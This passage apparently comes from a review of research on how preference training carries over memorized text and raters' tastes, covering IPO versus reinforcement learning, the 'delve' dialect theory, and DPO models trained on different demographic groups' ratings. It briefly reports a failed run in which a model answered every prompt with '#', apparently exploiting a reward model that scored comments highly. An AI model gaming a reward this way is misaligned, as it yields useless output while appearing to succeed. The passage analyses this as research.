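The direct method was identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. It retained more of the preference data than reinforcement learning did because it trains the model to make the preferred text itself more likely, token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model learns only from scores on its own answers, and those scores contain very little information about the wording of the answers in the preference data.

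The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the direct method started from different models. The direct method also reproduced only 0.6% of the file paths, barely more than reinforcement learning did, so the large difference applies only to the ordinary passages. Pappu and colleagues also found little recall through reward models in other tests, including some with larger models and some with ordinary language instead of code.

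None of this measures raters' tastes, because the researchers labeled the programs by rule instead of having people judge them. A chatbot could also learn from one rater's choices to avoid caveats without being able to reproduce any of the answers that person read.

One failed training run shows how a reward model can pass on a simple preference without passing on the text of its training examples. With a very weak penalty, the model answered every prompt with "#", the symbol that starts a comment in Python. The reward model was trained on ordinary programs that were all labeled as good, and 40% to 50% of their lines were comments. Pappu and colleagues suspect that it learned to give comments a high score. The accident came from the dataset, not from a rater, but a rater's dislike of caveats is similarly simple, and a reward model could pass it on in the same way.

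The penalty's drawback is that it also preserves what the model memorized before reinforcement learning. When the model had first been trained to imitate the programs, it reproduced the invented file paths 54.8% of the time. That figure didn't change under a strong penalty, but fell to 12.6% under a very weak one. The model retained between 43% and 47% of 319 memorized ordinary passages at every penalty strength. The contractors who wrote model answers for InstructGPT could therefore have left traces of their wording that later training on preferences did not remove.

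### Does "delve" come from where raters live?

A popular explanation for chatbots' frequent use of "delve" is that companies hire raters in countries such as Nigeria, where the word is supposedly common in formal English. This is right only if preference training made such words more frequent, raters prefer texts that contain them, and the raters' dialect explains that preference. There is reasonable evidence for the first claim, little for the second and almost none for the third.

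*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) reports that "delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in biomedical abstracts from 2020 and 14.38 times per million in those from early 2024. Juzek and Ward also searched collections of several national varieties of English and found no variety in which the overused words were especially common. But most of these collections have only about a million words, so a word as rare as "delve" was before chatbots might appear in one of them once or not at all. The search could easily have missed a real difference between dialects.

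A later study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before and one from after the training that turned it into a chatbot. Both continued the same 9,853 abstracts. The chatbot version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words and the original 0.6 times. The lower rate reflects only about one occurrence, so the exact ratio is unreliable. But of 32 words that other researchers had linked to chatbots, 28 were more frequent after the training.

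That training included preference training (DPO), imitation of sample answers, and work on safety. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause, though the comparison can't separate its effect from those of the other training.

To test whether raters like the words that had become more frequent, researchers recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia. Participants chose between two abstracts that Llama had written about the same research, one with many of these words and one with few. The researchers excluded "delve" and 20 other well-known chatbot words because people might recognize them.

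After the researchers removed inattentive participants, who made up nearly half of the group, 4,039 choices remained. Participants chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time. The researchers call this highly significant, but their main test treats the choices as independent, although the same people judged many pairs and the same 30 pairs were used repeatedly. A second analysis, meant to allow for this, gives the same 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 points. Its published significance test compares the estimate with zero instead of 50%. The estimate is about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, and chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in eight.

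If the preference is real, even a win rate of 52.4% could matter. It corresponds to a score gap of 0.10, which at $\beta = 0.1$ would raise the share of word-heavy answers from 50% to 72%. But the results for "nuanced" don't fit well with the idea that raters' preferences made these words more common. "Nuanced" had the largest increase of any word, yet participants chose the word-heavy version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% when it did not. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off.

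In the earlier study, 201 participants in India showed no significant preference for abstracts with the overused words. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they tended to choose the other abstract. By then they may have associated the word with AI, so their reaction isn't a good guide to how raters reacted in 2022.

Neither experiment included a comparison group from the United States or Britain. Readers there might have made the same choices, in which case the raters' location would not explain them. Juzek and Ward mention other explanations unrelated to dialect. Raters tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots. People who skim an unfamiliar text may also take impressive vocabulary as a sign of quality. Showing the same pairs to people of similar ages in several countries would help separate these explanations.

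Even if the dialect theory is right, "delve" would be an example of pool bias, not of one rater's fondness for the word. Neither study checked whether any individual rater favored it.

### Chatbots trained on different groups

A more direct test is to train separate chatbots on different people's judgments and compare their answers. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with ratings from 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers to prompts about gender and rated them for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The answers came from a model without safety training, so that some would be offensive.

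The researchers used DPO to train one version of a model on women's toxicity ratings and another on men's. They did the same with ratings of emotional awareness from liberals and conservatives, and from White and Black participants. The two groups in each comparison supplied equal numbers of ratings. They repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' new answers on scales from 0 to 1.

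| Groups compared | Quality scored | First group's models minus second group's |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

These differences are between 3.5 and 4.9 percentage points of the scale. The larger percentages in the paper's summary instead describe the participants' own ratings. The statement that men rated answers "18% less toxic" refers to odds, so if half of the women called an answer toxic, about 45% of comparable men would.

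Two of the effects are puzzling. Conservative and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. A rater's leniency cancels out only when the same person rated both answers in a pair. Each participant rated five answers drawn at random from 1,761, so they would seldom have rated two answers to the same prompt. Many of the training pairs therefore probably combined ratings from different people, and an answer could win merely because its rater was more lenient.

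All three differences were statistically significant across the seven models. But all seven were trained on ratings from the same participants, so their similar results don't show that a new sample of women and men would produce the same result. Only 138 participants were Black, which limits that comparison to about 690 ratings per group, so a few unusual raters could account for part of the difference.

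Training on two groups of raters chosen at random would show how large a difference arises by chance, but Ali and colleagues do not report such a control. In one of the earlier experiments on toxic comments, adding layers for random groups of raters changed a model's predictions about as much as adding layers for gender did.

Even if the effects are real, they are averages over people who often disagreed. Agreement on toxicity within each group ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A model trained on women's ratings has learned what those ratings have in common, but many individual women in the study would have rated the answers differently. Five ratings per person are also far too few to show whether anyone's taste is stable.

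How the researchers combined the ratings affected toxicity more than which group supplied them. Training on every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, and training on the majority's rating of each answer lowered it by 0.158. That 0.084 difference is more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. The number of training examples doesn't seem to explain it. Averaging each answer's ratings also leaves one rating per answer, but it lowered toxicity by 0.229.

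The expert and crowd labels in MultiPref would allow a similar comparison between two pools. To test a single rater's influence, researchers would need someone who had labeled thousands of pairs. They could train one reward model with that person's labels and another with those labels replaced by other raters', then optimize a chatbot against each. Counting the caveats in each chatbot's answers to new prompts might reveal a habit that doesn't show up in the reward models' accuracy.
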